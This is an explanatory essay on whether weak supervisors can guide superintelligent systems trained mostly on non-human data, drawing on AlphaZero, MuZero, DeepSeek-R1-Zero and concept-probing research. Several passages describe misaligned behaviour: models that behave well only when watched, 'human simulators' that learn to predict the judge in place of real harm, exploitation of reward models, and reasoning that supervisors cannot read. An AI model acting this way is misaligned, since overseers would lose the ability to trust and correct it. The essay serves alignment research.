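# Weak-to-strong supervision of superintelligent systems that learn from non-human data

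## What the question is and what it assumes

In weak-to-strong supervision, a less capable judge trains a more capable AI system. The judge, or *weak supervisor*, may be a person or another model, and it supplies the labels or rewards from which the stronger system learns. Researchers study this because they expect AI systems to become more capable than the people who train them, which would make every human supervisor a weak one. Much of the work so far uses language models, which have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including writing about right and wrong. A harder case is a system that gained most of its knowledge from other sources, such as games against copies of itself, simulations, sensor readings, and trial and error. The question is whether a weaker judge could still guide such a system, and whether what the system learned under supervision would carry over to situations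 where nobody can check its behavior.

### How people train AI systems today

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training begins with *pretraining*, in which the network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to give the actual next word a higher probability. Developers repeat this over a large part of the internet. Nobody has to label the text, because it already includes the word to be predicted. Learning structure from data without labels is called *unsupervised learning*, and the variant that predicts one part of the data from another is called *self-supervised learning*. (Some authors classify pretraining as supervised learning instead, since each prediction has a right answer.) The method isn't specific to text, so a network can also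 learn to predict the next frame of a video or the next reading of a pressure gauge.

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial and error. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an agent that learns to maximise a numerical reward through repeated experiments on a task. At each step the agent observes its situation, acts and receives a reward *r*. Training makes the agent more likely to take actions that lead to a larger expected total, *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ and so on. A chess program that receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss can learn openings and sacrifices that nobody showed it.

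*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) puts people into that loop. The language model writes two answers to the same request, A and B, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, to score answers. The higher A's score is relative to B's, the more likely it should be that people prefer A. Developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning, with these scores as its reward.

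Developers usually use these methods in sequence. *AI Finds A Way* describes models learning first from internet data, then gaining special skill in mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning. According to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, developers increasingly look for improvements in the stages after pretraining.

This recipe depends on people in two ways. They wrote the training data, so a model learned about harm and honesty largely from sentences in which people used those ideas. They also judge the output. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI in 2023, told 80,000 Hours that RLHF rests on the assumption that people can tell which of two responses is better. He thought this was mostly true for the tasks ChatGPT did at the time, but expected it to stop being true as systems took on harder work.

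### When both supports weaken

Definitions of superintelligence differ in how capable a system must be. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) uses the word for AI "vastly smarter than humans". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, require a system to be more capable than large organisations of people. Supervision becomes difficult well below either level, once a system is better than its judge at the task in hand. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give the example of an assistant that produces a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human judge cannot tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, lists the limited human capacity to give accurate and consistent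 feedback among the weaknesses of RLHF even on present tasks.

The other support, human authorship of the data, is weakening for a different reason. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that high-quality human data is running out in mathematics, coding and science, and that agents will eventually generate far more data by interacting with their environments. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics, which started from about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

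Silver and Sutton also want agents to rely less on human judges. They argue that an expert who rates an action before its consequences are known limits the agent, because the agent cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment, such as a resting heart rate, an exam result or a measured level of carbon dioxide. A further network would choose and combine these signals to suit the user's goal, and the user's satisfaction would correct that network over time. A small amount of human feedback would thus steer a very large amount of autonomous learning, which is a form of weak supervision. Experience in this design is therefore not quite the same as *non-human data*, in the strict sense of material that no person wrote, demonstrated or labelled. For example, a user's report of a headache is part of the agent's experience,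 but it is still human data.

Silver and Sutton advocate learning from non-human data, and Silver has since founded a company to pursue the idea. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes his aim of a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", and adds that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still expect substantial progress from language models. The idea has nonetheless attracted serious investment, and Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts the company's value at $5 billion. Genewein and colleagues make the milder claim that self-generated interaction data may relieve a shortage of good human data fairly smoothly.

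Losing either human training data or the ability to assess a system's work need not be disastrous, as long as the other remains. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing itself, had no human games to learn from, but anyone who knows the rules can see whether it has won. A language model that writes code its judge can't understand has at least learned from people what sabotage is. A self-taught system whose work nobody can assess has neither human concepts learned from data nor a human check on its results.

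### Skill, value and goal

A system can carry skills, values and goals from training into a new situation, and treating them as one thing causes much confusion. Suppose a man learns to drive in a town full of speed cameras and then moves to the countryside, where there are none. He keeps his *skill*, so he can still steer, brake and park. He also keeps his *values*, the standards by which he ranks conduct as better or worse. If asked, he says, correctly and sincerely, that passing a village school at 60 kilometres an hour is worse than passing it at 30. Then he drives past the school at 60. A *goal* is an outcome that someone's actions tend to bring about even when circumstances change, and his had always been a clean licence, which in town required driving slowly. While he stayed there, nobody watching him could have told the goal of avoiding fines from the goal of safety.

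None of these definitions requires consciousness. A model has a value in this sense if it can rank conduct, and a goal if its actions steer toward something. Leike made a closely related distinction when he told 80,000 Hours that RLHF trains a system to avoid the mistakes people would find. The system might generalise from that to avoiding all mistakes, or only the ones people would find.

### The worry and the hope

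Methods that work on today's language models may work because those models learned from people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes argues that current models get their competence largely from imitating people, which is why developers can so easily get them to behave helpfully and honestly. He expects brain-like systems to follow, whose competence would come from reinforcement learning alone, and developers would then lose this advantage. Testing offers limited reassurance because, as Leike pointed out, a system that wants to help behaves the same under observation as one that only pretends to when observed. Nobody can run a safety test in the situation that matters most, where the system could actually seize power. In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, simonskade calls the step into that situation the "distributional leap" and concludes that developers have to predict how values will generalise,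 since they cannot observe it.

The hope is that the supervisor does not have to teach very much. A mother who speaks no French can tell her bilingual son to speak French to his grandmother because he already has the ability. Burns and colleagues reason similarly that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the weak supervisor only has to bring it out, which they call *elicitation*. In their experiments, small models supervised larger ones, and the larger ones did better than their supervisors. If this carries over to systems that learned from the world directly, a weak supervisor with imperfect labels might be enough.

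### The hope as an argument

Stated in steps, the hope comes to this:

1. Much of what a superintelligent system knows will come from non-human data.
2. The system will still represent the things people judge by, such as harm, honesty and consent. (To *represent* something is to have a pattern of internal activity that tracks it.)
3. Labels from a weak supervisor pick out those representations, and not the supervisor's errors.
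4. What the labels pick out governs what the system does, also where nobody can check.
5. The supervisor can itself be a model, and stronger models can replace it in turn, without its errors growing.

This is a reconstruction from several sources. Burns and colleagues state assumptions close to parts of it in an appendix on their own alignment plan. They assume that concepts such as honesty will be natural to a future system and feasible to elicit, and that the elicited concepts will either withstand heavy optimisation or not have to. They do not consider these assumptions valid by default. *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (beren, 2023) separates the second step, whether a language model represents human values correctly, from the fourth, how to "bind" an agent to them through reinforcement learning.

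In the appendix, Burns and colleagues also assume that the model they start from, before any supervision, is intelligent but has no long-term goals of its own. That assumption is fairly natural for a network that has only predicted text, but much less so for a system trained entirely to pursue reward, which may have acquired goals before the weak supervision begins. A plan for self-taught systems therefore has to change goals, or keep bad ones from forming, as well as elicit knowledge.

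### If a premise fails

The first premise concerns how hard the case is, and the hope does not depend on it. Even if systems went on learning mainly from human text, they could surpass people. If Anyone Builds It's *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, which did some of what its programmers would do at the board, such as considering how a game might continue, but much faster and more accurately. Human judges would still be outmatched, but the concepts they judge by would be in the training data, and experiments on language models would be much better evidence about the systems that matter. AlphaProof suggests a mixture, in which a system learns first from human material and then from a far larger quantity of experience. For such a system, it would matter whether the later training leaves the earlier concepts intact.

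If the second premise fails, the system has no concept of consent for the labels to pick out. The supervisor would have to teach it from scratch, and the system would learn it only as well as the supervisor can label it. A partial failure might be worse, because it is harder to notice. For example, a system trained on physical simulations might track damage to bodies very precisely but have no concept of humiliation. Given examples of harm, most of which involve injuries, it could learn to detect bodily damage instead and still agree with its supervisor nearly every time. It would then fail to recognize harms that involve no physical injury. Researchers use the term *ontology mismatch* for cases where a system's concepts divide up the world differently from the concepts people use to state what they want.

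Ordinary training can work against the third premise. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 actions as harmful or harmless and gets 100 wrong, always by missing harms that take years to appear. A model that reports real harm agrees with 900 of the labels, while one that reports what the judge would say agrees with all 1,000. Training that rewards agreement favours the second model, known as a *human simulator*, unless real harm is much easier for the network to learn than the judge's opinions. Burns and colleagues take this danger seriously because they expect future models to be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if those models learn from human data as current ones do. The first premise may help here, because a system that has seen little human text might be poor at imitating its judge, but it might equally be poor at understanding what the judge meant.

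The driver passing the school illustrates a failure of the fourth premise, because he ranks speeds correctly but his ranking doesn't affect how fast he drives. An elicited capability would still be useful if this premise failed. Burns and colleagues consider using one as an oracle that people consult by hand, for instance to ask whether a piece of code contains a backdoor. They also consider turning it into a reward model and training a system against it. This use is more demanding, because a system trained hard to raise a score can find ways to raise it while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which is known as *overoptimisation*.

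The fifth premise matters because people do not get smarter as fast as the machines do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike explained that his team wanted to hand as much alignment work as possible to an automated system, which they would first have to align. In the plan that Burns and colleagues adopt, that system works out how to align much stronger ones, and the process repeats. If each handover in this chain preserved 95 per cent of the correct judgements and nothing restored the rest, about 60 per cent would be left after ten. The premise holds only if each new model corrects at least as many errors as it inherits or adds. Otherwise people would have to supervise every new system themselves, and each would exceed their abilities by more than the last.

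## How a system learns without human data

Some systems already learn from non-human data, and a few of them play board games better than any human. But "without human data" can mean several things, because people can supply examples to imitate, state the rules, set the tasks and score the results. The table shows how much of this work people did for five systems.

| System | What people supplied | What the system produced | What determined the reward |
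|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Expert games, hand-designed features, the rules of Go | Games against itself | The rules |
| AlphaZero | The rules of chess, shogi or Go | Games against itself | The rules |
| MuZero | A game that returns positions or screens, and scores | Games, and its own model of how the game works | Results and points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | A text-trained model, questions with known answers | Worked solutions | A program that checks answers |
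| Absolute Zero Reasoner | A text-trained model, software that runs code | Exercises and solutions | The result of running the code |

Only AlphaZero and MuZero learned entirely from non-human data. The newer DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Absolute Zero Reasoner both started from networks already trained on a great deal of human text, although the Absolute Zero Reasoner generates its own exercises.

### From expert games to none

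DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* describes its two kinds of network, one that selects moves and another that evaluates positions. Training began with games between human experts and continued with reinforcement learning on games the program played against itself. AlphaGo then won 99.8 per cent of its games against other Go programs and beat the European champion 5–0.

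*AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes DeepMind's next version, which learned without human games. It started from random play and received only the stones on the board as input. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion. The match shows that a program can reach the top of Go without human games. It doesn't show that human games had been holding AlphaGo back, because AlphaGo Zero also merged the two networks into one and dropped both the hand-designed features and the fast random games that earlier programs used to judge a position.

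### AlphaZero step by step

AlphaZero extends the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), AlphaZero started with the rules, a network whose layout matched the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves (which set the amount of random exploration), and a maximum length after which a chess or shogi game counted as a draw. It had no opening book or table of piece values.

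The network *f* takes a board position *s* and returns two things:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here p lists a probability for each possible move, and v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is. The network's weights, θ, start at random values, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores how the game might continue. During training, each search consists of 800 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves, favouring moves that the network rates as probable, that led to good positions in earlier simulations, or that the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the average for every move along the line. Promising moves therefore receive more and more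 simulations. The search returns π, the share of simulations that went to each move. If there are three legal moves and the search tries them 560, 160 and 80 times, then π = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, drawing each move at random with the probabilities in π. At the end, the rules give the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position from the game can now serve as a training example, with π as the target for p and z as the target for v. An algorithm adjusts θ to reduce the *loss*, a measure of how far the outputs are from these targets:

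l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. If the network gave v = 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term multiplies each move's share in π by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, adds up the products and reverses the sign. If the network's probabilities for the three moves were p = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), this comes to about 1.39. It would fall to about 0.80, its minimum, if p were equal to π. The last term, c‖θ‖², is the sum of the squares of all the weights multiplied by a small constant c. It penalises large weights, which helps to keep the network from fitting chance features of particular games.

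Because the search looks ahead, its π is usually a better guide than the network's p. Training p to match π therefore makes the network stronger, which makes the next search better. The formula uses no human opinion about good chess.

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports the full evaluation of AlphaZero. The system trained on chess for about nine hours, with 5,000 specialised chips generating the games. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess world champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It also won 91.2 per cent of its shogi games against the champion program Elmo and 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero examined only 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, so its advantage came from choosing which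 positions to examine. During self-play it also discovered the common human chess openings without being shown them.

The algorithm is general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate instance of it for each game, and the one that plays chess can't play Go. In *AlphaZero*, a post on the same results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged that AI systems that master a specific skill often fail when the task changes even slightly.

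### MuZero and its invented board

AlphaZero's search needs the rules, because it has to work out which position follows each move. Few tasks outside games come with an exact rulebook. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, therefore had their system, MuZero, learn a substitute made of three functions:

- The representation function h turns the observations so far, such as recent board positions or screen images, into an internal state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
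- The dynamics function g takes an internal state and a possible action, and returns the expected reward and the next internal state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes an internal state and returns move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

MuZero can now search without running the game. It applies h once to get a starting state, then applies g repeatedly to predict where a sequence of moves would lead.

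To train these functions, Schrittwieser and colleagues start at some moment t in a recorded game and feed the model the next five moves that MuZero actually made. After each imagined step k, they compare three outputs with the record of the real game. The reward r should match the reward the game gave at that point, and the probabilities p should match those from the search MuZero ran there. In a board game, the value v should match the final result. In an Atari game, it should match the points from the next several steps, with later points counting for less, plus the search's estimate of everything after that. Training adjusts all three functions together. The function h has no target of its own, so it improves only to the extent that better internal states lead to better predictions.

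This procedure never compares the internal state with the board, so the two need not match. Suppose two chess positions differ only in the placement of a pawn that can no longer affect the game. MuZero could give both the same internal state without playing any worse, because the best moves and the result are the same. It could also divide up positions in ways that have no name in chess. Schrittwieser and colleagues treat this freedom as an advantage, since MuZero doesn't waste capacity on irrelevant detail. But it is a drawback for a supervisor, because it permits an ontology mismatch, which would undermine the second premise.

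MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with less computation per position. On 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041 per cent of the level of human testers, and it beat the best earlier system in 42 of them. Searching longer helped much less in Atari than in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned model was less accurate in Atari. MuZero was not given the rules, but the game itself still enforced them and provided the score.

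### Language models that learn from checked answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained by trial and error. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network trained on text, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program checked the final results, for example by running code against test cases, and rewarded correct ones, with a further reward for the right format.

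The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers earn 1 and the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. The model then becomes more likely to produce answers like those with positive scores. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, its accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, though nobody had shown it how.

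Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and produced about 5.3 million answers that no person wrote. But people had chosen the questions and written most of what the base model learned from. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) try to remove the need for people to choose the questions. They argue that a system that surpasses people may learn little from human tasks, so their Absolute Zero Reasoner writes its own. Each exercise involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The model must infer one of the three from the other two, and running the code in Python checks its answer.

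The same model proposes exercises and solves them. It receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer. Its reward for proposing an exercise is 0 if the solver always fails or always succeeds, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's average success rate. For example, the reward for proposing an exercise that the solver gets right in 2 of 8 attempts is 0.75. This formula gives the highest rewards for exercises that the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as a preference for moderate difficulty.

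Averaged over mathematics and coding, the resulting models scored 1.8 points higher than earlier ones trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. The title's "zero data" is accurate only for this last stage of training, because the models started from networks already trained on text. Larger networks gained more, with improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for those with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights. A better base may give reinforcement learning more ability to build on, though larger networks may also learn more from the same exercises.

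### Where human purposes enter

Suppose a programmer reversed the sign of z in AlphaZero's formula, so that a loss counted as +1 and a win as −1. The network, the search and the self-play would run exactly as before, and AlphaZero would presumably become superb at getting itself checkmated. Its developers' wish for it to win enters the training only through z. They can safely rely on that one number because the rules of chess settle who has won, and there is nothing more to winning than what the rules settle. (Even so, they had to decide what to do about games that went on too long.)

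Mathematics problems and programming exercises come close to this, since a program can check a final answer. Most of what people want from a language model is harder to check. DeepSeek also wanted its released model, DeepSeek-R1, to give helpful and harmless answers, which no program can verify, so it trained reward models. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared, and the safety model learned from 106,000 answers labeled "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek had avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because its developers had seen systems exploit them. In the final stage, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because more of this training could lead to the same problem.

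Silver and Sutton write that earlier reinforcement learning agents never advanced from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems with many, seemingly ill-defined ones. They expect grounded rewards to make this possible, and their candidates include profit, sales, exam results, likes and energy consumption. Each of these is measurable but only approximates what people want. For example, a student can pass a Spanish exam and still be unable to order lunch in Madrid. Silver and Sutton propose letting users correct the mix of signals, but the system then depends again on a judge who may understand it poorly. Even a system that learns chess through self-play, without a human teacher, needs someone to specify its purpose.

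### Whether experience will displace human text

Silver and Sutton forecast that experience will overtake human data, partly because good human data is running short and partly because imitation preserves mistakes. An agent that had learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by appeal to spirits, and one that had learned 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past such ideas by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think an agent that cannot do the same will only repeat what people already believe. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought and expect self-taught systems to find more efficient ones. If they are right, supervisors would no longer be able to read a system's reasoning, which is one of the few parts of its work they can read now.

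In 2019, Sutton argued that the biggest advances in AI have come from large amounts of computation and little built-in human knowledge, a view he called the "bitter lesson", according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. He has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake" and hold that the world is far more complex than any simulator. If they are right, self-play in simulations alone would not be enough to reach superintelligence. An agent would sooner or later have to learn from the world itself, which is slower and provides no automatic score.

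One reason to keep text as the base is that a system learning by trial and error needs some attempts to score better than others. AlphaZero could begin with random moves because even a random game of chess ends in a win, a loss or a draw. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, and it would almost never write a valid proof or a working program by chance, so nearly every attempt would earn the same low score. Pretraining on text gets a model to the point where some of its attempts succeed. Text also covers an enormous variety of tasks, and Silver and Sutton themselves say that this breadth is why the field turned from reinforcement learning to language models. The systems they cite as signs of the new era, such as AlphaProof and DeepSeek's models, started from human material.

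None of this proves that text is indispensable. Animals learn without it, and a richer environment might offer easy early successes that lead to harder ones. But nobody has shown that this works across anything close to the range of tasks a language model can handle, and none of the five systems in the table is both general and trained without human text.

### Where the bet stood in late 2026

The most prominent attempt to build such a system is Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, which he registered in London in November 2025. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* relayed a report that he was raising about $1 billion, which would be the largest first funding round for a European start-up. Welingelichte Kringen's later Dutch article, *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*, puts the sum at $1.1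 billion and names Nvidia, Google and a British state fund for AI among the investors. *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. By September it had added six "cofounders", several of them from Google DeepMind. Kahn describes its plan as using the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems to build superintelligence.

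These are signs that serious people believe in the approach, but they are weak evidence that it works. The first premise doesn't depend on Silver's success, though, because it requires only that *much* of a system's knowledge come from non-human data. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks already generates millions of examples of such data, and methods like Absolute Zero could generate far more without anyone writing new questions. On present evidence, a system that learns from both human and non-human data, like AlphaProof, seems more likely than a purely self-taught one.

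But a system that starts from human text can still become difficult to follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason in a mixture of English and Chinese that people found hard to read, because its reward depended on the answer and the format, not on readability. When DeepSeek added a reward for using one language consistently, the model's performance fell slightly. More worryingly, a model that Zhao and colleagues built on Meta's Llama occasionally produced disturbing passages of reasoning while it trained only on coding exercises. They called this an "uh-oh moment".

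## Whether self-taught systems form concepts that people share

The second premise of the hope is that a system will have the concepts people use to make judgments, even if it learned mostly from non-human data. Board games are a good test because programs such as AlphaZero learned them without human examples, and people have been writing down their own ideas about these games for centuries.

### Ignorance, mismatch and disagreement

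Suppose three caterers cook for a guest who keeps kosher, the Jewish dietary law. Anna has never heard of it, so she lacks the concept. Carla knows the rules but serves bacon because it's cheap, so she has the concept but gives it no weight. Ben thinks keeping kosher means avoiding pork, so he gets many menus right but then serves shrimp. He has an *ontology mismatch* because he sorts food into two groups, as the guest does, but puts some foods in a different group than the guest would.

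Here, a concept is any rule c that assigns a number to a situation x, such as 1 for a kosher meal and 0 for any other. If z(x) is the system's internal activity in that situation, the system's own concepts are the quantities that a simple formula can compute from z(x).

- In ignorance, situations with different values of c produce the same z, so no formula could recover c.
- In an ontology mismatch, z does distinguish these situations, but none of the system's own concepts has the same boundaries as c. The nearest one, c′, may agree with c in familiar situations and depart from it elsewhere.
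- In disagreement, one of the system's concepts matches c everywhere, but the system gives it a different weight when it ranks outcomes.

Each problem needs a different remedy. Anna needs lessons. Ben needs examples where his rule and the real one give different answers, since more pork dishes would teach him nothing. Carla needs a reason to care, which lessons about shellfish won't give her. But a supervisor who sees only a few ordinary menus might not be able to tell Ben from someone who understands kosher food.

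### Why concepts might converge

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the best-known reason for optimism. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He argues that the information you need about a system from far away is usually much simpler than the system itself. For example, the Sun contains an enormous number of particles, but you need little more than its mass, position and velocity to predict a planet's orbit. Wentworth claims that such summaries are the concepts people normally use, and that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn approximately the same ones. In his slides for the Topos Institute, he makes this claim for most, but not all, human concepts.

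*Natural Latents* (2025) gives mathematical conditions under which two systems' concepts translate into each other. For example, if X₁ and X₂ are two long batches of tosses of the same bent coin, the coin's bias Λ *mediates* between them, because anyone who knows the bias learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The bias is also *redundant*, because either batch alone is enough to estimate it closely. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

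Suppose two systems make the same predictions about the coin but use different internal variables, Λ_A and Λ_B, each meeting both conditions exactly. Given Λ_B, the two batches are independent. But X₁ alone determines Λ_A, and so does X₂ alone. Two independent batches can always give the same value of Λ_A only if Λ_B already fixes that value. The same argument works in reverse, so each variable determines the other and a translation exists. *Natural Latents* adds that the two parties still have to work out which words refer to which variables, which is hard. It presents convergence as something its results suggest, not as its main finding.

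The concepts that matter most may not meet these conditions. A coin's bias shows up in every batch of tosses, but consent that one person gives another in private may leave hardly any trace outside their minds. More generally, according to *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021), how good an abstraction is depends entirely on the questions someone wants to answer with it. Systems that need to answer different questions may therefore keep different summaries. *Natural Abstractions*, a later critique, separates the hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical description of it and questions both the progress of his research and its relevance to alignment.

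The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is based more on measurement. The hypothesis is that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge toward a shared statistical picture of the world, even if the models differ in design or learned from different kinds of data. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) formalizes this idea by assuming that each kind of data, i, comes from the same underlying reality through its own function gᵢ. A photograph of a dog and the words "a dog" therefore have a common source. A network that represents its data well in effect inverts gᵢ, so networks trained on photographs and on text should learn the same representation, up to some mathematical transformation.

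*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues checked whether different models place the same items close together. One such measure is the fraction of an item's nearest neighbours that two models share. If four of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, that item scores 0.4. Better models tended to have higher scores.

However, a high similarity score can arise by chance, and this is more likely with larger models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by randomly shuffling the pairing between items, so that a dog in one model might be matched with a teapot in the other, and measuring how high the score still got. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after this correction, the upward trend with model size largely disappeared on measures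 that compare the overall arrangement of items. The trend survived on measures that compare neighbours, although the distances between those neighbours did not converge in the same way. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise notes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to the overlap of nearest neighbours, and that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

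If a system groups cases much as people do, this helps a supervisor, because a label on one case should carry over to similar cases. It helps less with strange cases, which are not much like any of the labelled ones.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot settle what a representation is about. Two networks might group the same photographs because both recognise cows, or because both recognise the grass that cows usually stand on. Agreement between models may also reflect human choices about what to photograph and mention, because people took the photographs and wrote the sentences the models were trained on. A better test of whether self-taught systems form human concepts needs a system that was never trained on photographs or text produced by people.

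### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied AlphaZero because it learned without human data. Earlier researchers had found human concepts inside networks trained on human data, but those networks might have absorbed the concepts from that data. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero by self-play for a million steps and saved copies along the way. They then took positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the value of many chess concepts in each. Some concepts came from the scoring formula of the chess program Stockfish 8, and they wrote another 116 themselves.

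For each concept, layer and saved copy, they trained a *probe*, a small formula that tries to read the concept from the network's activity:

ĉ = w · z + b

Here z is a list of the 16,384 activity values in one layer, and w gives each of them a weight. Training chooses w and b to bring the estimate ĉ close to the true value c, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the concept itself, and its accuracy would then not show whether AlphaZero represents the concept. For concepts with a continuous range of values, McGrath and colleagues measured success by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. For comparison, they also trained probes that took only the board position as input, and probes that predicted random numbers instead of a concept.

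Probes found many of the concepts in the network. When a probe predicted Stockfish's overall score of a position, r² was very low early in training, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and exceeded 0.75 in the middle layers from 64,000 steps. At that level, the probe's squared error was less than a quarter of what guessing the average would give. Probes could also tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. A second training run gave very similar results.

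McGrath and colleagues then asked which concepts best predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. *Material*, roughly the total worth of a player's pieces, mattered from about 16,000 training steps, and king safety and mobility from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the piece values that best fitted AlphaZero's estimates were close to those in conventional chess theory.

Probes of AlphaZero did poorly on some concepts, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, and scores for a few concepts stayed close to zero throughout. This doesn't prove that AlphaZero lacked them, because a probe with few nonzero weights can miss information spread across the board. Low scores for a complex concept such as "threats" are even harder to interpret, because AlphaZero may not compute threats, or it may compute them but rate their importance differently from Stockfish.

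In one case, McGrath and colleagues could tell that an apparent failure to represent the concept was really what they call a "difference of opinion". They looked at the positions where the probe was furthest from Stockfish's overall score. In all 12 where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore a half-finished exchange because another part of the program plays it out, while AlphaZero's network has to take account of it.

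The probing method shows only correlation. A probe for king safety might instead detect something that accompanies king safety, at least in human games. The researchers acknowledge this and add that no value of r² marks the point at which a concept is definitely present.

They also trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting points and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening. Two runs assigned one reply probabilities of 93 and 89 per cent, and the other two assigned a different reply 89 and 86 per cent. Chess theory rates the two replies about equally. AlphaZero reliably learned the distinctions that winning depended on, but chance seems to have decided between options that made little difference to the result.

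### Concepts that people had to learn

Probes can find only concepts that people already have. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for those that AlphaZero has and people lack. They started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves, and compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. For each comparison they searched for a direction v in the network's activity that satisfied

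v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity in the chosen line and z⁻ the activity in a rejected one. The direction v then stands for a possible reason for the choice. (For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.)

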